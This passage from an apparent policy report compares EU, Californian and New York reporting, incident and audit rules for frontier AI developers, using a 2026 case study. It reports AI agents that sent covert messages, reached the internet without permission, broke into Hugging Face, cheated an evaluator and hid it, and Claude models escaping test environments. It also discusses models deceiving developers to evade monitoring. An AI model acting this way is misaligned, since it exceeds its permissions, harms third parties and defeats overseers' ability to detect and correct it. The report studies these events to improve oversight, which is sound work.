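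DIGIT can also write rules, and the law specifically allows it to consider new reporting requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. California's agency has no comparably broad power and would usually need the legislature to act. DIGIT's capacity is less certain, since Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, a deputy director, only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

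New York also exempts these filings from its freedom-of-information law, but the exemption for internal-use assessments cites the section on public documents, while the duty to file the summaries is in the next section. The legislature almost certainly meant to protect the summaries, but a journalist or competitor could challenge the exemption in court.

The table compares the main duties of the largest providers. Most of the EU deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which binds only its signatories.

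| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers subject to these duties | Those with models above 10²⁵ operations on the EU market | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California, if the model is developed, released or operating in New York |
| Registration | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
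| Safety framework | Within four weeks of the notice; to the AI Office five business days later | On the company's website; yearly review | Same as California |
| Report on each model | To the AI Office by release day; usually updated every six months | On the company's website by release day | Same as California |
| Internal use | A description within the model report | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Summary to DIGIT every three months, or on a schedule DIGIT accepts |
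| What may stay secret | Most details, from the public; almost nothing, from the AI Office | Trade secrets and security details in public documents; the internal-use summaries | Same as California |

### One model's filing calendar

An invented company, Northwick, shows how these deadlines fit together. It has headquarters in San Francisco, staff in New York and $2 billion in yearly revenue, and it has signed the EU Code. On 1 September 2026, it starts training its first model large enough to fall under all three sets of rules. Its staff begin using the model on 1 December to write code and run experiments, and customers in the EU, California and New York get access on 1 March 2027.

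Neither state law gives a starting date for the summaries due every three months. In the calendar, the three-month periods run from the first day of internal use for California and from the day the law takes effect for New York.

| Date | Filing | Recipient | What no overseer knows yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | Safety framework under California law | The public | How the model will behave |
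| By 15 September | Notice that the model will exceed 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | What the model will be able to do |
| By 20 October | Safety framework under the EU Code | AI Office | The results of any tests on the finished model |
| 1 December | None | Nobody | That staff have begun using the model, for which tasks and under what supervision |
| By 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement and safety framework under New York law | DIGIT; the public | The same, because the statement describes the company and the framework describes its plans |
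| 1 March | First summary of internal risk | California's Office of Emergency Services | Risks that Northwick did not assess, and the evidence behind the summary |
| 1 March | Transparency report for both states | The public | Details that Northwick redacted or summarised |
| 1 March | Model report | AI Office | Whether Northwick's account is accurate, and how customers will use the model |
| 1 April | First summary of internal risk | DIGIT | How Northwick uses newer models that it has not assessed |
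| By 1 September | Updated model report | AI Office | Changes since March that Northwick considered too small to report |

Three months pass between the first internal use and the first report about it. During that time, Northwick may use the model to work on its own code and help build the model's successor, while outsiders cannot test it. The Commission knows from the September notice that the model exists and could ask about it, although the Commission's powers are clearest once a model is on the market. Northwick would have to report a critical safety incident separately and much faster. Without one, New York receives its first summary a month after the model's public release.

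Northwick could report sooner by choosing an earlier date for its first summary. It could report less if it had no staff in New York and neither developed nor ran the model there, because the RAISE Act would then not apply to this model until release. If it kept the model for its own use, the transparency report and the EU model report would never come due, and the two state summaries would be the only regular filings about how it was using the model.

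### What overseers learn about internal use

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 show why this gap matters. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) explains that OpenAI had turned off safeguards against dangerous hacking to test the agents' abilities. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model that the public had never used, so a report triggered by a model's release would have come too late to warn anyone.

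The state summaries are supposed to cover such models, but neither law specifies what a summary must contain. Developers must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, and only their own frameworks determine when they assess that risk. A company whose framework calls for a new assessment only after a large jump in capability might have nothing to summarise for several quarters. The EU Code requires the model report to describe how the provider has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, but doesn't require specific figures.

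*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests what to put in these reports. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the systems on which models run. Most earlier researchers had counted a model only if nobody outside the company could use it. The paper's definition is more useful to an overseer because a model sold to the public may still have far more access and freedom inside the company than customers can give it.

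They list questions about the capabilities of these models, their uses, the safeguards and the company's internal rules. Because companies may not be able to answer everything at once, they suggest starting with four questions that they consider valuable and fairly easy to answer:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the models' capabilities differ from those of the company's public models?
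- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question deserves the most attention because a model that helps train its successor could introduce errors or sabotage that nobody notices and that persist in later models. An overseer can track from quarter to quarter what share of changes human experts review, whereas a general description of safeguards can stay the same while practice changes. The accompanying question about methods is still necessary because a company could count a quick glance as a review.

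Some of the other suggestions have greater drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues would like companies to report how much of their internal computing goes to models doing privileged tasks, which could indicate how fast they are automating their research. But they acknowledge that a sudden increase might reveal a company's strategy and lead rivals to speed up. They also suggest that companies regularly report their models' scores on tests of programming and research skill, but concede that the best models may be nearing the maximum scores. Asking companies how their internal and public models differ will probably stay useful for longer than any particular test.

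For sensitive answers, they recommend a short public report and a fuller confidential one for regulators or trusted evaluators. They would require a new report after any significant change in internal use, or after 90 days, whichever came first. If starting to use a new model for privileged tasks counted as a significant change, Northwick would have had to report around 1 December rather than 1 March. But the company would decide what counts as significant, and it might rush its reports if changes were very frequent.

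A stricter duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because they would have to disclose whatever they found. Charnock and colleagues would reduce this pressure by keeping the harshest findings confidential. That would protect a company's reputation, but the company might still fear that a regulator would act on the findings.

They admit that outsiders cannot easily verify a report without access to the company's internal models and systems, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because the reports leave a written record that officials can later check against the facts. This seems too optimistic, because a record deters a company only if someone is likely to discover the facts, and few outsiders could do so without internal access. New York's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also exempts statements that a developer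 made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

Congress has not required AI providers to file regular reports. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress or federal officials require companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Paperwork, duplication and common templates

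Critics of the state laws worry about duplication. The law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes the act as another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm American innovation. The administration has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers both laws likely targets.

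The two states' rules on regular reports conflict very little. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Government Technology reported that Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark". A company can use the same framework and system card in both states, and it will probably send both offices nearly the same summary of internal risk. Davis Polk advises companies to reuse the procedures they set up for California. The extra work comes mainly from New York's registration and any rules DIGIT adds.

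The EU differs more from the two states. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that a provider can sell the same model everywhere but write detailed documents for Europe and minimal ones elsewhere, because documents cost little compared with training. If so, American officials may know less than the AI Office about an American company's model. Schwab and colleagues also cite the opposing view that the EU Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so customers elsewhere benefit too. Both views can be right, since a safeguard may spread to other markets while the evidence that it works goes only to the AI Office.

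Mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts a document written for another, would reduce the duplication and this difference in knowledge. Present laws allow little of it. New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, but only for incident reports, and Davis Polk found that no such rule existed. Neither state law allows a provider to submit its EU model report instead of a quarterly summary.

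Different definitions make recognition harder. A comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues found that California's "catastrophic risk" has no direct counterpart in EU law, so an assessment that satisfies one authority may not satisfy the other. DIGIT could probably use its rulemaking power to accept the relevant parts of a model report and ask separately for whatever is missing.

The RAISE Act also allows DIGIT to share the summaries with other government bodies, and Narayan proposes that states exchange such filings through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states that have no reporting law of their own. However, New York's exemption from disclosure applies to its own records law, so a copy held in another state might have less protection.

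A more serious objection is that companies may file reports that satisfy the law but contain nothing useful to officials. A vague paragraph could count as a summary of an internal assessment, and an office with a handful of staff might not notice what was missing. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had far more detailed information and still acted too late, so longer reports alone would not solve the problem.

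If every provider answered the same questions in a common template, an official could more easily see which company had skipped one, or whose human review had declined. The extra work might be modest, since Charnock and colleagues expect companies to spend most of the effort on setting up the first report. They also describe a proposal to match the length of a report to the change in risk. A company would write a full report after a large jump in capability, but in a quarter with little change it could mostly confirm that its earlier argument for safety still held.

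Companies may treat the questions on a template as the limit of what they need to disclose. Bank returns also show that a standard form works poorly for risks its designers did not foresee. On a better form, providers would have to report a few comparable facts, such as the share of training changes that experts review, and then explain in their own words what else could go wrong.

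## Reporting incidents

California, New York and the EU require AI providers to report incidents separately from their regular reports, often within days, but only if the event meets a legal definition. In August 2026, a California official concluded that the year's best-known AI incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, did not meet the state's definition.

### From the first sign to a shared lesson

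Before a company can report an incident, someone at the company or a program that monitors the models must notice that a model has done something it should not have. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had software that searched its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run on the tests involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

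Outsiders sometimes notice an incident first. Hugging Face announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must follow news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. California's Office of Emergency Services has a confidential online portal where members of the public can also report incidents, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But the victim of an attack may not know that an AI model carried it out, or whose model it was.

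Whoever notices the problem then must reach someone who understands it and can stop the work. In a large company, one team may see the strange behaviour while another repairs the damage, and neither may know enough to recognise it as an incident. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern. Staff who receive its most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Evidence can also be lost during a delay. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, explains that the European Commission expects providers to keep records before any incident occurs, because information about the lead-up is easily lost or overwritten.

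Next, the company decides whether the event meets the legal definition. It has an interest in the answer, and if it decides not to report, the authorities may never learn that it considered doing so. Neither state law requires the company to record its reasons.

The first notice can be short. California and New York require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Early accounts are often incomplete. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice about Hugging Face on 21 July, and added a week later that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. Both statements omitted the warning signs that staff had seen in May, which OpenAI included in its August account.

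An overseer needs a fuller report after the initial one. Signatories of the EU Code must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report covering the chain of events and the root cause within 60 days of resolving it. In California and New York, a company that learns more may amend its report but does not have to, so officials could be left with a few sentences written in the first days.

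The company also usually investigates itself. OpenAI did ask METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review would be brief and would answer specific questions rather than search comprehensively for root causes.

Finally, other companies need to learn of an incident soon enough to avoid the same failure. California will publish a yearly summary of incidents from 2027, and New York from 2028. Both summaries will be anonymized, so the public will not learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) notes of California's. The two offices may pass individual reports to other parts of government, but neither law sets up a way to warn other developers quickly. The reports may be more useful to legislators. Bommasani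 and colleagues argue that incident reports can show which problems existing regulators could handle and where officials need new powers.

### Which events count

California and New York define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. An event qualifies if it fits any of these descriptions:

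- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

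Most of these descriptions apply only after someone has been harmed. If a criminal group stole a model's weights, the first description would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt, even though the group could already be running the model without safeguards. The California law's employee protections use a broader definition that includes property damage resulting from stolen weights, but this definition does not expand what the company must report.

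Only the description of deception can warn officials before any harm occurs. It is also the hardest to apply, because the company must make three judgments on which reasonable engineers could disagree: whether its model was deceptive or merely found a way around a barrier, what the test was designed to provoke, and whether the danger of a catastrophe has materially increased.

The EU rules cover more events. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice applies this requirement to deaths, violations of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. A single death is enough to require a report, whereas a risk is "catastrophic" under the state laws only if it involves mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The theft of a model's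 weights counts as a cybersecurity breach under the Code even if nobody is hurt.

The EU and Californian rules also share gaps. A comparison cited by Schwab and colleagues found that neither requires companies to report near misses or to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. Neither allows for faster escalation when a harm would be irreversible.

### What starts the clock

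| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, for signatories |
| What starts the clock | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved |
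| Deadline for the first report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same as California | No separate deadline |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, then a final report |

California's law does not define "discovering". A company could argue that it discovers a critical safety incident only when it concludes that an event meets the definition, so a slow internal investigation would postpone the deadline. The attorney general could reply that the company discovers the incident when its staff learn the facts. Until a court or the legislature settles this, the start of the 15-day reporting period will be uncertain, possibly by weeks.

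New York's wording leaves less room for delay. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul had proposed the same terms as California, which give developers 15 days to report and require a report only once an incident has definitely happened. Legislative leaders negotiated the shorter deadline and extended the duty to cases where a developer reasonably believes an incident has happened. The final rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), depends on which facts the developer has learned, so a company cannot postpone the deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. American banks have 36 hours to report, but that period starts only when the bank determines that an incident has occurred, which gives the bank more influence over the date.

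New York's law still does not define when a company has "learned" of an incident. An engineer may know about one three weeks before the legal department does. Courts often treat what employees learn in their work as their employer's knowledge, but it is less clear what happens when several employees each know only part of what occurred. DIGIT, the state's new AI office, could use its rulemaking power to clarify this.

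The EU Code's deadlines depend on how serious the harm is. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. The two days start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the event. For example, if investigators took a month to trace a power cut to an AI agent, the two days would start only then.

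The American 24-hour rule applies only when lives are in immediate danger from an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, which usually means that someone has been harmed. If a developer lost control of a model that was about to hurt people but had not yet done so, the rule might not require the developer to call the police unless the model had also deceived the developer. A responsible company would surely call anyway, but the law should make this duty clear.

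Both state laws also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but reserve the penalties for failing to do so for large ones.

### Reporting duties elsewhere

Few countries outside the EU have gone even this far. Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four parts: a body that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. If one part is missing, officials cannot enforce the duty in practice. Across twenty jurisdictions, the researchers found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of incident reporting, but only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in EU law, and the third requires Brazil's courts to report problems with generative AI within 72 hours.

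Nine of the 27 provisions apply to providers. Only three of those nine are binding and in force, all of them in the EU. Elsewhere the duty to report usually falls on a company that uses the model or on a public body. Korea, for example, has binding rules for providers of general-purpose models but requires incident reports only from financial companies. Of the eight provisions that concern public authorities, six refer to reporting systems that do not yet operate. Under the other two, public bodies report to another part of the same government.

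Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law covers two of them, France and Germany. If an American company's model caused serious harm in one of the other eight, officials there might have to rely on news reports or on whatever California or the EU chose to share.

### The OpenAI incident as a test of the rules

On 12 May 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run left a message for other agents, although the company had not given them a way to communicate. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff opened an incident the next day. They closed off the access they knew about, which also erased the agents' messages. But the managers leading the response did not know that agents had been exchanging messages,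 and they allowed the tests to resume.

Within days the agents were communicating again. They began breaking into Hugging Face around 10 July and obtained some private data. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed it on 21 July.

No public account mentions a death, an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage, so under California's law the incident would be reportable only if it involved a kind of deception the law covers. It arguably did. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's finding that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed its tests to measure hacking ability, not whether agents would evade the company's own controls, and some of the behaviour occurred in training.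 The company later called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of AI.

However, breaking through a security barrier is not necessarily deceptive, and it is debatable whether the agents demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI published its full account sixteen days later, so the state may have reached its view without some of the most relevant facts. LawAI, a legal research group, found it "far from clear" whether the breach would have triggered a report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. New York's law was not yet in effect, but its definition would have raised the same questions.

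OpenAI could also cite the state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In its August account, it describes the internal research model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure.

The EU Code fits the facts better, because it specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches and OpenAI has signed it. However, it is unclear whether EU law applies to internal tests. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, notes that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and that the duty to report incidents also relates to market access. This would probably exclude the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and copied some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. If it was on the EU market by then, OpenAI would have a weaker case for exemption.

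OpenAI has filed an EU report about a related incident in the spring, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson would not disclose when the company filed. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires. The filing also does not prove that the Act covers internal agents, because a company may report an incident just to be safe.

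Even if the OpenAI incident had met all three definitions, the deadline would have depended heavily on when the company "discovered" it. The table shows the deadlines for three possible discovery dates. OpenAI says only that the team saw the first signs in late May, so the table uses 31 May for that date. For the EU Code, it uses the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

| Possible start of the clock | California | New York, if in effect | EU Code |
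|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May: a team has seen the unauthorised activity | 15 June | 3 June | 5 June |
| 5 July: security staff open an incident | 20 July | 8 July | 10 July |
| 20 July: staff connect the activity to Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |

If the deadlines are counted from 20 July, OpenAI's public notice came out before all of them. If they are counted from 5 July, it came out after all of them, though only a day after California's. The two earlier dates could apply only to what the agents had done by then, since the agents had not yet attacked Hugging Face.

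In California, OpenAI could make a strong case for 20 July, when its staff first understood what had happened. The case for 5 July would be stronger in New York than in California. By then OpenAI's staff collectively knew that agents were communicating without permission, had reached the internet and had disrupted the company's own systems. It is uncertain whether those facts supported a reasonable belief in a critical safety incident, especially if each team's knowledge counts separately. The case for late May would be weaker still, because the team had seen some rule-breaking but little sign of how far it would go.

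An earlier report might have helped even if the state had not ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. A New York deadline of 8 July would have required someone at OpenAI to write down what the company knew before the attack on Hugging Face began. Doing that properly would have meant asking other teams what they had seen.

After the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's and that none of them triggered the state's reporting rules.

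### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic learned of its own four break-ins only when it searched old test records after OpenAI's disclosure. In each case, Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment. The records held about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly 35,000 for each incident, so the incidents were far too rare for staff to find by reading a sample. Anthropic first counted three, so four may not be the final number.

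All three reporting deadlines share a weakness, because they start to run only when a company discovers an incident or learns certain facts. If Anthropic had not searched its records, it would have had nothing to report and no deadline to miss. A company that fears bad publicity therefore has a reason not to search. Neither state law would have required Anthropic's search. The EU Code comes closer because it requires companies to track incidents, but checking news reports and databases, as it instructs, would not uncover an event recorded only in the company's own files.

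Legislators could count the reporting deadline from when a company should have known about an incident, or require companies to search their records when a competitor reports a new kind of failure. The second option seems more practical because companies would know exactly when to search and what to look for.

### Learning from near misses

In May, OpenAI's team saw something closer to a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The American aviation industry has collected reports of near misses for fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake and survived. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines.

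The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to collect confidential reports the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over and set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it. NASA's analysts read the reports for urgent hazards, sometimes phone the person who wrote one, and then delete identifying details. They send alerts to the FAA and to manufacturers, and publish lessons in a monthly newsletter.

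The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The violation must also have been unintentional and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the person must not have been found in violation during the previous five years.

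People choose whether to report to the system, so the number of reports cannot show how often incidents happen. A sudden rise might mean that flying has become more dangerous, or just that more pilots have heard of the system. Once analysts have deleted a reporter's details, they also cannot ask that person new questions.

NASA's reporting system is so successful that it receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many of them about minor or familiar events. Reporting fatigue can affect both the people who file reports, who stop if the forms take too long or nothing seems to change, and the analysts, who may miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones. The problem could be much worse with AI companies, because their monitoring software might flag thousands of attempts by agents to get around a restriction each week, more than an office as small as DIGIT could read. Companies could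 report monthly totals for common types of event and individually describe only those that were new or came close to causing serious harm.

Neither California nor New York has an equivalent of NASA's role. New York's office must consider sending incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue the company, and California's office can share reports with other agencies. An incident report might reveal that a large developer broke its own safety framework, a violation that carries a penalty of up to $1 million in California. Both states keep the reports out of public records, but neither promises leniency to a company that comes forward. The European Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

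California protects employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send them monthly updates on any investigation.

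SB 53's whistleblower protections might not cover an engineer who notices strange network traffic while maintaining servers, because the engineer's job might not qualify. Reports of near misses might not be covered either, because a near miss might not look like a specific and substantial danger. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that outside organisations that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation.

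### Whether immunity weakens deterrence

The main argument against immunity is that people take fewer precautions if they can avoid punishment by confessing. Some pilots file a report with NASA after any possible violation, mainly as insurance against penalties. An AI company could similarly run risky tests and report whatever went wrong, expecting the report to protect it from punishment. Economists have modelled how much leniency an authority can offer before this happens. Aviation's rules help limit the problem by excluding deliberate violations and accidents, and the five-year condition prevents anyone from relying on the waiver repeatedly.

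These limits may work less well for companies than for pilots. A pilot is on the plane, and so has a strong reason to be careful even if the FAA imposes no fine. An AI company gains from testing its models quickly, while much of the harm may fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face. It is also harder to decide whether a company's violation was unintentional. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone, but it chose to run the tests with reduced safeguards and without the monitoring it used elsewhere.

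Penalties deter a company only if officials find out what it did, and in 2026 nobody outside Anthropic could have found its four incidents. If immunity had been the only way to learn about them, it would probably have been worth granting. The best compromise may be to give employees broad protection when they report in good faith, and companies a much narrower one. If a company promptly reported a near miss, a regulator could agree not to use the report as evidence against it, but could still penalise the conduct if other records proved it. The company would lose that protection if it had acted deliberately, if someone had been seriously harmed, or if it had reported the same failure before and not fixed it.

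## Checking whether a provider's account is true

Regular reports and incident notices give an overseer only the provider's own account. An outsider can test that account by checking whether the provider followed its safety framework, whether the argument in its risk report holds up, or how the model behaves. People call all three checks "audits", so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose Northwick, the invented company from the filing calendar, promises in its framework to test a new model's hacking ability before staff use it. An auditor could confirm from dated records that Northwick ran the test on time. Someone reviewing the risk report might still object that the test was too easy to show that the risk was low. An independent tester might also get a higher score from the same model by giving it better tools, in which case Northwick would have kept its promise but underestimated the model's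 hacking ability.

| | Compliance audit | Review of a risk report | Independent model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | What can the model do, and how does it behave? |
| Inputs | The framework, internal records, interviews with staff | The report, preferably unredacted, with supporting data and answers from the company | Access to the model, preferably including its written reasoning |
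| Procedure | Turn each promise into something checkable and look for proof that staff kept it | Break the argument into claims and judge each one | Set the model tasks, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and score the results |
| Output | A list of promises kept and broken | A verdict on each claim and on the conclusion | Scores and examples of behaviour |
| What it cannot show | Whether the framework is strict enough | Whether the company held back contrary evidence | How the company uses the model, or what it does in situations nobody tested |

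### Auditing a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company must decide when it invites such a review: who does the work, what they may see, how they measure compliance, what they publish, whether a bad result delays the company's plans, and when the next review takes place.

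No existing type of firm is an obvious choice to review compliance. The "Big Four" accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of checking compliance but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues published their paper. Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two, although shared responsibility can make it unclear who is accountable for a mistake.

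The evidence reviewers are allowed to see matters even more. Published policies and organisation charts show only how a company intends to govern itself. Internal reports show how it turned those intentions into procedures, and interviews show whether staff follow them. Reviewers with access to code and monitoring systems can check what staff told them.

The paper's "minimalist" option is a single review in which an accounting firm reads the policies and charts. The company then announces that a review took place and changes none of its plans. An outsider would learn almost nothing. In the "comprehensive" option, accountants and AI specialists examine all four kinds of information every year, the company publishes a summary, and it delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Both count as third-party reviews, so outsiders can learn little about a review from that term alone.

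Vague promises are hard to check. OpenAI's first framework described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", and Anthropic's said the company "may" consult outside experts before some decisions, so the company could hardly break that promise. Homewood and colleagues recommend commitments that specify a trigger and a response, such as a test score above which the company must consult an expert. A reviewer can then look for the score and the record of the consultation. But audits give a company a reason to promise less, as does California's requirement that it follow its framework.

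Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Their employer may worry about legal liability, since a review showing that it knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it for negligence. Private interviews and whistleblower protections reduce the problem.

### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in early July 2026. It requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law closely follows those of California and New York, which only require a company to describe how it uses third parties.

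The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published under the act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must assess the company's internal controls as well as its compliance. The signed report states whether the company has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and describes the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest.

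The audit covers only the section of the act that contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. The duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor would probably check whether the company has a procedure for handling incidents, because the framework must describe one, but need not check whether the company reported every incident to the state. The audited section also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, the law therefore requires the auditor to judge whether the company's statements about that risk are materially misleading, which is much harder than checking dates and signatures.

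Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) found nothing in the law that gives any state body an explicit right to the full text. Illinois officials may therefore see no more of an audit than the public does, unlike bank examiners, who see nearly everything while the public sees very little. The act does exempt unredacted copies in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain some full reports, perhaps through an investigation.

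### The White House Accord

The federal government has asked for outside audits without requiring them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026, uses the term that Trump has adopted for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino lists four layers of control that companies developing frontier models should set up:

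1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the system and receives reports from everyone involved.

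Large companies control their finances in much the same way. Managers set rules for recording and approving payments, internal auditors check that staff follow them, an outside accounting firm examines the accounts, and a board committee oversees the auditors. The auditors need this committee so that they can report to someone other than the managers whose work they check.

For companies listed on American stock exchanges, the law backs this arrangement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, makes chief executives personally certify the accounts and puts independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. It also created a public board to inspect and discipline audit firms. The accord has no equivalent powers and creates no regulatory requirements. Because the external auditor reports to the company's own board, the public might never learn what the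 auditor found. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so they will help decide what their auditors check.

There is little sign so far that the voluntary White House AI safety accord has changed what companies do. The signatories already followed several of the recommended practices, according to Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026). Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cited the accord when it gave METR staff access to its internal information, but Amodei had promised this access more than two weeks before the signing.

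### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

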